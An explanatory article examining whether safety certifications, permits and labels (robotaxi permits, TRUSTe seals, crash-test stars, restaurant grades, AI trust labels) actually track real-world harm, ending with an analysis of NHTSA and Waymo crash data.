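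An outside auditor can use the standard to look for gaps, such as a safety case that never mentions people in wheelchairs. This examines the product more directly than an audit of office procedures does. But a company can have a complete safety case and still be wrong about how often its cars will crash, and the auditor usually sees only the evidence the company has gathered. A passenger who reads that a robotaxi company has "passed an independent safety audit" should look for the auditor's name, the standard, the date and the published findings, because the audit may have covered only how the company trains its remote staff, for example, and not how its cars drive.

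### Labels for device security, and for AI

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has labelled smart devices such as routers and cameras since 2020. The label has four levels. For the lower two, the maker declares that it meets requirements such as avoiding universal default passwords and providing software updates. For the upper two, a laboratory also tests the device, and the highest level includes attempts to break into it. Labels expire, so shoppers need to check the agency's public list to see whether a product's label is still valid.

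The American equivalent is the Cyber Trust Mark, a shield logo for internet-connected devices. The White House (2025) launched it in January 2025, with the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator. According to a notice from the FCC, the communications regulator that oversees the programme, another label administrator withdrew that August and UL Solutions followed in December. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that UL Solutions left after the regulator's chairman looked into its connections to China. On 13 April 2026 the FCC (2026) chose the ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator, but the two still had to finalise how the programme would work. Anyone who sees the shield on a box can first check whether the programme has begun issuing labels.

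Both labels are about protection against hacking. They are relevant to safety because a hacked device can hurt somebody, but neither label indicates how often a robot bumps into people or a voice assistant gives bad medical advice.

No government appears to have launched a comparable consumer label for how an AI behaves. Some private marks are specific to AI but cover other things. Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies AI models whose makers had permission to use their training data. This matters to musicians and writers, but it has no bearing on whether a chatbot gives the right drug dose.

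### American vehicle certification

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards set requirements for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and the maker attaches a label by the driver's door declaring that the vehicle meets them. NHTSA doesn't approve models before sale, though it can test them later and order recalls. The standards don't cover how well software drives, so a robotaxi with good brakes and poor software could legally carry the label.

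NHTSA has long encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments for their software. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on these documents, and that companies have tended to submit general descriptions.

A passer-by can learn slightly more from the vehicle identification number, which is visible through the windscreen. A search on NHTSA's website shows whether the car with that number still needs a recall repair. An open recall is a reason for caution, but a clean result means only that nobody has ordered or announced a recall that still applies to the car.

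### California's permits

California requires permits on top of federal certification. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which a company needs before it can charge for rides. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies held the permit for testing with a driver in June, and six had received the permit for testing without a driver. A company that advertises itself as "licensed in California" may therefore only have permission to test with a safety driver.

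California tightened its rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company must now drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy ordinary-sized driverless cars. It must also submit a safety case. According to Covington, companies objected because the state requires more of a safety case than UL 4600's definition does, but the DMV rejected the objection.

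The mileage requirement is weak evidence by itself. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues used, 4.06 crashes per million miles, 100,000 miles would produce only about 0.4 crashes. If a company covered that distance without a crash, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its crash rate of 30 per million miles, more than seven times the human rate. Driving that far without a crash is also only about 1.3 times as likely at Waymo's rate as at the human rate. The requirement also sets no maximum number of crashes.

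California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover what happens when a part fails or when every part works but the design can't handle a situation. It must also cover how the company manages AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company also has to report collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck during testing. State officials evaluate all this and may consult outside experts. They must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, but Covington notes that the rules don't define the phrase. A permit therefore implies that officials found the risk acceptable, not that it is below any published figure.

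A company can also keep a permit for some time after problems appear. Cruise's cars had been blocking emergency responders in August 2023, but the company still had its permits on 2 October, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. According to the Assembly committee, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet instead. The DMV can now limit where, when and in what weather a company drives, so a bystander has to check a permit's conditions as well as whether the company has one.

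To carry paying passengers without a driver, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes the review of Waymo's request to expand its service area and add a new vehicle, the Ojai. Officials reviewed Waymo's passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as helping riders find the right car, answering calls during a ride and handling complaints. They also asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children from riding.

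San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys. It said stalled Waymos had blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. The officials replied that it is up to the DMV to judge whether the cars can operate safely on public roads, and approved the plan on 14 August. A bystander can therefore infer very little about crash rates from the approval beyond what they could infer from the DMV's own permit.

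### Britain's authorisation test

Britain plans to authorise vehicles before they drive themselves. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally" in the places and conditions specified. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. What counts as acceptable will largely depend on a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle.

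The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of that statement, published in June, which would require self-driving vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought it too low for machines. The government answered that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one could delay vehicles that would make the roads safer.

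This is closer to a claim about harm rates than anything else in the table, but it includes no number. The government considered requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and rejected the idea partly because small trials won't produce enough data to show whether a company has met such a target. That reason is sound, because Kalra and Paddock calculated that such evidence would take about 275 million miles without a death. Officials would instead judge behaviour, such as how a vehicle responds to hazards and adapts to the weather. Authorisation would mean that the vehicle drove like a good driver in the tests. Evidence on harm would come later, in a yearly government report on the whole fleet.

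An authorisation takes effect only when it is entered in the planned public register, so a vehicle that the register doesn't cover is not authorised, even if its maker says it is. The entry must name the company responsible. The government can suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, and must then update the register as soon as possible.

London's first robotaxis, which Uber and Wayve put into service on 3 September, have private hire licences, like ordinary minicabs (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible. A separate permit for driverless passenger services has existed since 15 May, but no operator in London had completed even its first stage when the cars started work. A passenger who sees a private hire licence on one of these cars can infer that a human is in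 charge, but not that any authority has found the software fit to drive alone.

Britain will also restrict what companies can call their vehicles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", that will be restricted from 7 January 2027. Companies may then use them in marketing to the public only for vehicles the government has authorised, or listed under an older law, as able to drive themselves. A firm can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because that describes one feature. A separate offence covers marketing that uses other wording to mislead people. Once the restriction starts, a buyer who sees "self-driving" in a British car advertisement should be able to infer something about the vehicle's legal status, though until then the word may be only a slogan.

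### One lookup from start to finish

A pedestrian in San Francisco who sees the name Waymo on a car with nobody in the driver's seat can look up the company on the California DMV's website. The spring 2025 version of the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) has separate lists for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, and Waymo LLC is on all three. Its deployment entry covers San Francisco, among other places, at all hours, in all weather and at all speeds. The entry for another company, Nuro, covers only fair weather and speeds of 25 to 35 mph. With an entry like that, a bystander can compare what she sees on the street with what the state has allowed.

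She should also check the date, because in that version the deployment list is dated March 2024, a year earlier than the list above it. This is almost certainly a typing error, since the list includes San Jose, where the DMV didn't approve Waymo's deployment until 17 March 2025. She can find the error only by comparing the list with another official document, the Public Utilities Commission's letter of August 2026.

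The same letter confirms that Waymo may carry paying passengers and gives its carrier number, TCP 38152. She can enter that number in the commission's online search to see whether the underlying carrier permit is still active. But if she stopped there, she would miss a restriction on where the cars can drive. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. So her last step is to search the DMV's recent announcements for the company's name.

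The bystander now knows who runs the car, where it may drive and which authorities gave permission, but she can't find out why the DMV was satisfied. The permit list doesn't include the safety case, and any outside experts who review one for the state have to keep it confidential. The list also covers the company's whole service, so she can't tell which version of the software is driving the car in front of her.

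Texas publishes a little more. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a private copy of the state's official record, shows that Texas authorised Waymo on 5 May 2026, and that on 1 September the company had 736 active vehicles there and no closed complaints. The state might have received other complaints that it hadn't yet closed.

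## Do safety marks and grades track real safety?

To find out whether products with a certificate or permit do less harm than others, researchers have to measure harm independently of the certifier. There is little evidence of this kind for AI marks because they are so new. The evidence for older marks on websites, cars, restaurants, phone apps and breast implants is better, but mixed.

### A website seal that was a bad sign

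In the 2000s, hundreds of websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether these sites deserved more trust than others, using about 529,000 of the web's most popular sites from a list kept by a large US internet provider.

To measure trustworthiness independently of TRUSTe, Edelman used ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software visited websites, typed a new email address into each form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. The table also includes a rival seal, from BBBOnline.

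| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy, according to SiteAdvisor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The TRUSTe seal appeared on 874 of the 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) and 50 of the 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38%). This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, and a ratio below 1 means that the seal was evidence against a site. A visitor who knew nothing else about a popular site should have put the chance that it was untrustworthy at 2.5%, and raised that to 5.4% on seeing the seal.

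Economists call this adverse selection: the people or companies most eager to take part are worse than average. A dubious website gains a lot from looking respectable, and TRUSTe made that fairly easy. According to Edelman, it relied mainly on applicants' own statements about their practices. It charged up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from applicants it rejected. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a test address entered there received 485 emails a week.

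The seal seems to have got worse over time. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 members, none of which SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. (This is lower than 5.4% presumably because it includes members outside the list of popular sites.) The comparison assumes that sites that were bad in 2006 had always been bad. If that is roughly right, respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and worse sites then took advantage of it. Because visitors rarely found out which site had sold their address, they were unlikely to notice the decline and start ignoring the seal. TRUSTe itself told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

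TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when he published an early version of his paper. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It added that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. Two of the four bad sites Edelman had named, including Maxmoolah, were no longer members, and TRUSTe said a third had appeared on its list because of a database error. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months and that its practices "were bad all along".

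The objection to SiteAdvisor has some merit. Edelman sat on its advisory board, and a site could obey all of TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's test, because the rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send. But SiteAdvisor's strictness would explain the result only if it affected TRUSTe's members more than other sites. That could have happened if members ran more complicated sites, with more that could go wrong. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads. The gap was smaller, but members were still significantly worse.

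In a comment below the reply, Carolyn Hodge offered a different defense of TRUSTe. She wrote that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies, while TRUSTe's was to make companies change. That may be useful work, and a scheme can improve its members even if they remain worse than average. But a visitor who sees a seal wants to know how trustworthy the site is now, not how much it has improved.

TRUSTe did not always do the checks it promised, either. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission charged that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual recertifications of member sites between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

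BBBOnline did better, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. But the evidence is thin. If its 287 sites had been untrustworthy at the ordinary rate of 2.5%, about seven would have been, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. The stricter checks also took longer, and most people saw the laxer seal instead. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates in all, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

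### Crash-test stars

Crash-test ratings are the best example of a mark that tracks real safety. The US government has published frontal crash-test results since the 1979 model year and has converted them into star ratings since the 1994 model year. Testers crash a car into a barrier and measure the forces on the dummies inside.

Kahane (1994), in a report for NHTSA, compared the test results with deaths in real head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, so differences in roads, weather and ambulance times largely cancel out. When the cars weighed the same and both drivers wore seat belts, the driver of the car with the better test result was 20% to 25% less likely to die.

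*Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) applied a similar method to two-car crashes in Swedish police records. Euro NCAP is the European programme that awards stars. People in five-star cars were 10% less likely to be injured at all than people in two-star cars, 23% less likely to be seriously or fatally injured, and 68% less likely to die. The last figure has a margin of error of plus or minus 32 percentage points, but even the low end, 36%, is a large difference.

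Carmakers can still design for the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, took seven small SUVs with its top rating for crashes at the driver's-side front corner and crashed them at the passenger's-side front corner. Only one did well enough for a top rating there. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the institute had been testing.

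The US stars rate only how well a car protects the people inside it in a crash, so they give a pedestrian almost no information about whether the car will hit her.

### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, soon after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage from restaurant kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade to display in the window. Inspectors arrive unannounced and score the kitchen out of 100. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

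Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, before and after the change. It estimated that the grades cut admissions by 20%. Inspection scores also rose, and customers' spending began to respond to hygiene. For years this was a leading example of how a simple public grade can protect people.

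Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more years of hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had therefore been unusually high and would have fallen even without the grades. To test this explanation, they repeated the calculation for other Southern California counties as if each had introduced grades when Los Angeles did, and found the same apparent effect even though none of those counties had changed its grading.

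This doesn't prove that the grades did nothing. It means that the best-known evidence for them was mostly evidence of an outbreak ending.

The evidence is mixed on whether a restaurant with a better inspection score is less likely to make a diner ill. In the Seattle area, Irwin and colleagues (1989) found that restaurants with poor scores were about five times as likely to have an outbreak. In Tennessee, Jones and colleagues (2004) found across more than 160,000 inspections that restaurants with outbreaks had had about the same average scores as the others. Scores there also depended a good deal on the inspector.

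Bystanders also learn little from a grade when nearly every business gets the top one. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego had an A. An A there has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so seeing one barely changes the odds that a restaurant is safe, even if the inspector was careful.

### App privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required iPhone app developers to fill out a label listing the data each app collects. At launch, the labels carried a note that Apple had not verified the information.

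Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, installed 1,759 apps and recorded where each one sent data when it first started. About 22% of the apps had a label stating that they collected no data. Of these, 68.6% contacted at least one internet address belonging to a known tracking company, compared with 91.5% of the other apps.

These figures imply that apps that contacted no tracker carried the "no data" label about 2.9 times as often as apps that did. By that measure, the label was more informative than either website seal. Still, tracking was so common that seeing the label lowered the chance that an app contacted a tracker only from 86% to 69%, so a user who believed the label would have been wrong more often than not. Contacting a tracking company doesn't prove that a label was false under Apple's definitions, which leave out some kinds of data. But the researchers recorded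 only what each app did when it started, so some apps that contacted no tracker then may have done so later.

### The CE mark on PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark. Breast implants are risky enough that an outside certifier, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, had to approve the company's quality system. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

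According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect products or read business records, but had to act if it saw signs that something was wrong. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures.

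A British government review led by Bruce Keogh (2012) estimated that 15% to 30% of PIP breast implants ruptured within ten years, compared with 10% to 14% of other brands. It found no evidence that the silicone was toxic, but many women needed another operation.

Even without the fraud, the CE mark could not have helped a patient choose an implant, because every implant sold legally in the EU had one. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 1 among the products a surgeon could offer. A compulsory mark can protect people only by keeping bad products off the market, and this one failed to do that. EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to inspect manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

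### What separates the informative marks

| Mark | What it depends on | Are there surprise checks? | Who pays | Does it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | Mainly the site's own statements | Some, with test email addresses, according to TRUSTe | The site | Yes, but in the wrong direction (ratio 0.45) |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | Rules on privacy and a record of handling complaints | Unclear | The site | Perhaps (ratio 2.4) |
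| Crash-test stars | The result of crashing a real car | In the US, testers buy the cars from dealers | The US government; in Europe, often the carmaker | Yes |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Inspections of kitchens | Yes | Restaurants, through permit fees | Uncertain |
| Apple's privacy labels | The developer's own statement | Not as a routine | Nobody | Somewhat (ratio 2.9), though most "no data" apps contacted trackers |
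| CE mark on PIP implants | Factory procedures and documents | No, at the time | The manufacturer | No |

Six marks are too few to show which feature matters most, but measuring the harm itself, or something close to it, looks like the strongest candidate. A crash test produces a small sample of the harm. An inspector who records a fridge's temperature is measuring something one step removed from illness, while a certifier who reads a quality manual is checking something several steps removed from a ruptured implant. Nobody checked the privacy labels, yet they carried some information, probably because many developers had little to gain by lying and answered honestly.

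Grades are more useful than a simple pass because they can show differences among the products that pass, but only while the checker keeps the top grade hard to get. Euro NCAP has raised its requirements repeatedly, and the Fiat Punto went from five stars in 2005 to none in 2017 with much the same design. A buyer therefore needs to check the year of a rating as well as the number of stars.

Surprise checks matter most when a company could hide the problem during a scheduled visit. PIP's staff could put away the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived, but a carmaker can't strengthen a car that a tester has already bought from a dealer. Surprise isn't sufficient, though, since restaurant inspectors came unannounced and the benefit of the grades is still in doubt.

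For a mark to be reliable, companies must also face some risk of losing it. TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years, so its members had little reason to worry about how they behaved after certification.

Who pays for a mark seems to matter less than whether the payer can influence the published result. Companies paid for the marks in the TRUSTe and PIP cases, and those marks proved unreliable. Carmakers often pay for Euro NCAP's tests too, but the stars still track injuries. The difference may be that a carmaker can't switch to a more lenient body that also awards Euro NCAP stars, or keep a bad result out of the published list.

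*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) draws on certification in other high-stakes sectors to argue that AI needs independent certification focused on outcomes. The evidence from crash tests supports this. But a company can change a robotaxi's or chatbot's software overnight, whereas a car's steel frame is the same five years after the test. An AI safety mark would therefore have to name the version tested or depend on continuous measurement.

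### How people respond to AI labels

Most experiments on AI labels have tested whether people trust a labelled system more, not whether that trust is justified. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, used a real Swiss mark, the Digital Trust Label. Companies earn it by passing an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The 302 Swiss participants each rated two imaginary systems, such as one that diagnoses illness and one that recommends music. They then learned about the label and rated the same systems again, imagining that each system had it.

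| Rating out of 100 | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes system | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low-stakes system | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes system | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes system | 71.5 | 76.2 |

Every participant saw the label between the two ratings, and the study had no comparison group, so some may have raised their scores because they guessed the researchers expected it. Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. Some of the 12 people interviewed separately pointed out that the label didn't cover how often the AI was right, and worried that it could lead to "blind trust".

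In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing the label to only some people. In the first of three experiments, 128 people imagined that an AI called MyJob would screen their job application. Those who saw a certification label rated its competence almost one point higher on a seven-point scale. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a version of the label that listed the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. This version raised competence ratings by about half a point more than the plain label did.

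No audit had taken place, because MyJob didn't exist. The longer label named the seven requirements but gave participants no evidence that the system met them. Anyone designing a misleading label could list them too.

In the third experiment, with 846 people in Britain, trust rose by roughly 0.8 to 1 point, whether the AI judged applications or recommended music. De Almeida and colleagues report that after people had seen a labelled system, they trusted an unlabelled one less. Participants read that the second system had "not received a certification label", which real products don't advertise. Whether this reaction is sensible depends on how many good systems have the label. If audits are expensive, a careful small company may lose trust unfairly.

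Labels with several levels have a clearer effect on people. In an experiment from *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people saw imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness. Trust, acceptance and willingness to use the products all rose from red to green, and advertising slogans made no difference. The colours were assigned at random, and participants were not told how such ratings would be calculated.

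Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, had found the same with labels for data security and privacy. Treating an unlabelled product like a yellow one is reasonable if nobody has assessed it, but would be a mistake under a voluntary scheme, because companies with a red result would leave the label off and unlabelled products would be worse than average. In Pfeuffer's experiment, with 102 people, labels in words also produced more trust than coloured lights for the same level of protection, so part of a label's effect on trust comes from its format.

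Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but understood these seals least.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested formal verification, the strongest form of assurance. It is a mathematical proof that software has a certain property for every possible input, for example that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. The 520 participants imagined they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much to hand to an adviser. Depending on the participant, the adviser was an AI with no assurance, an AI with a certificate, a formally verified AI or a certified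 human.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust in the AI. The amounts people invested also didn't differ significantly between the three AI groups, and differences at least as large would arise by chance about half the time. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified AI, though the money was imaginary, and Tausch and colleagues suggest that a seal might influence behaviour without people noticing. This result is a reason to run a better experiment, but it isn't evidence that proofs change what people do.

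The wording may explain why the certificate had no effect here. Participants read that it "does not ensure that FinBot [the AI] functions correctly". In the experiments where labels worked, people saw no such blunt disclaimer. If the wording is the reason, honestly describing what a certificate covers makes it much less persuasive, which would be good for bystanders.

Participants then learned how their investment had done after five years. Half had gained 10% a year and half had lost 3% a year. If the trust ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about 81% of the time a randomly chosen person who gained would trust the adviser more than one who lost. This single result affected trust more than a mathematical proof did, even though participants had been told that the market was partly responsible for it.

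### Experiments that vary the quality behind the label

These increases in trust don't show that labels improve calibration. If someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that a system is trustworthy, a mark like BBBOnline's would justify raising that to 71%, but a mark like TRUSTe's would justify lowering it to 31%. Trusting a system more because it has the second kind of mark would therefore be a mistake. The participants had no way to know which kind they were looking at, and since the systems were imaginary, there was no correct level of trust to compare theirs with.

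To measure calibration, researchers have to put the same label on good and bad systems and let people use them. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes an online experiment that did this with 644 people and an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Each participant had either a reliable or an unreliable system, with or without a certificate. Before use, people rated their trust in certified systems at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 for uncertified ones, and were slightly less watchful with the certified systems. After use, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect.

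When a system turned out to be unreliable, people were more disappointed if it was certified, and this lowered their trust. But they also followed its correct advice more often if it was certified.

This suggests that experience can correct the impression given by a misleading certificate when errors are frequent and visible. People also seem to give more weight to a conversation than to a label. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who saw a label warning that the chatbot might flatter them felt just as understood and cared for as those who saw no label. A robotaxi passenger has less chance to learn from experience than the people with the bacteria detector had. Her rides would almost never reveal a high crash rate, so if a certificate made her too confident, she would probably remain too confident.

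*Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) describes another test with real differences in quality, using a simulated market for AI products. The researchers varied how many products were bad and how much sellers had to disclose, then compared people's choices with those of an ideally rational buyer. Hidden quality discouraged people from using AI, and partial disclosure could help them choose better. The researchers controlled what sellers disclosed, whereas TRUSTe's visitors and PIP's patients had to rely on information the companies themselves had supplied.

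## What do robotaxi crash records show?

Crash records record harm directly, so they reflect the real risk more closely than any mark or permit does. In the United States, anyone can read them online. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do in the same cities. For other robotaxi companies, the public can see a list of crashes but not the number of miles driven, so it can't calculate a reliable crash rate.

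### The federal crash list

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The duty starts when a company hears of the crash from any source, even a news story, whether or not it has confirmed the details.

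NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order on 16 June 2025. Until then, companies running driverless cars had to report almost any contact, and one reported a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Now they have five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They report less serious crashes monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car hit the other vehicle. A company can therefore leave out a minor bump in which another driver runs into its stationary car.

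Such bumps probably made up a large part of the old list. Teoh and colleagues analysed 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, and in 429 of them the automated car was standing still. If a company reported fewer crashes after June 2025, the new rule may be the reason.

Anyone can download the public version of the crash records as a spreadsheet from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, which also explains the data's limits. Each row gives the company, the vehicle model, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and usually a short narrative. NHTSA removes the exact day and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. Companies can also ask it to withhold the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. One crash can appear in several rows, so a reader has to use the column that groups reports of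 the same incident.

NHTSA publishes what companies submit without verifying it first. It later compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and it can penalise a company that leaves something out. Cruise had to sign a consent order because it had not fully reported the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Several organisations, including Consumer Reports (2026), commented to NHTSA this spring with concerns about redactions or about checking whether the reports are accurate and complete. NHTSA replied that independent verification would delay the reports and add to companies' work.

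California keeps a separate record. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars there have had to file a form for every crash that causes death, injury or any property damage. The state's record includes smaller crashes than the federal list now does, so a reader can't combine the two or compare their totals.

### Why the number of crashes can't rank companies

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. In San Francisco from 2021 to 2024, Cruise had 32 driverless crashes that a person might have reported to the police and Waymo had 25, but without mileage a reader can't tell which company crashed more often per mile.

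Waymo published its mileage, about 16 million miles in the city, which gives 1.56 crashes per million miles. Cruise's mileage is missing from the federal data. The same Cruise crashes would give a rate equal to Waymo's if Cruise had driven 20.5 million miles, equal to the region's human drivers' 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles if it had driven 13.3 million, and more than three times the human rate if it had driven 4 million.

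A small company can also look safe because its cars drive fewer miles. Across all cities, and including cars with a safety driver, Waymo had 89 such crashes and Zoox had 10. The lower count doesn't show that Zoox is safer, because nobody outside the company can tell from these records whether it drove more than a ninth as far as Waymo.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and a comparison with human drivers. The latest release runs through June 2026, by which time Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered the release in September.

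The table lists the crash counts behind Waymo's percentages. I calculated the first three rows from the differences Waymo published, so they are approximate.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Anybody injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
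| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |

The 95% figure rests on only three crashes. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. Waymo also relies on police reports to confirm that an injury was serious, and it leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the report in time. If it had missed three serious crashes this way, the reduction would still be 90%.

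The middle column is the human benchmark. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. It then makes three choices that affect the result.

When Waymo calculates the crash rate of human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's own rate is per vehicle, so the human rate should be too. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

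It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which raises the benchmark because those tend to be dense areas with more crashes.

Finally, it raises the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries are not adjusted this way.

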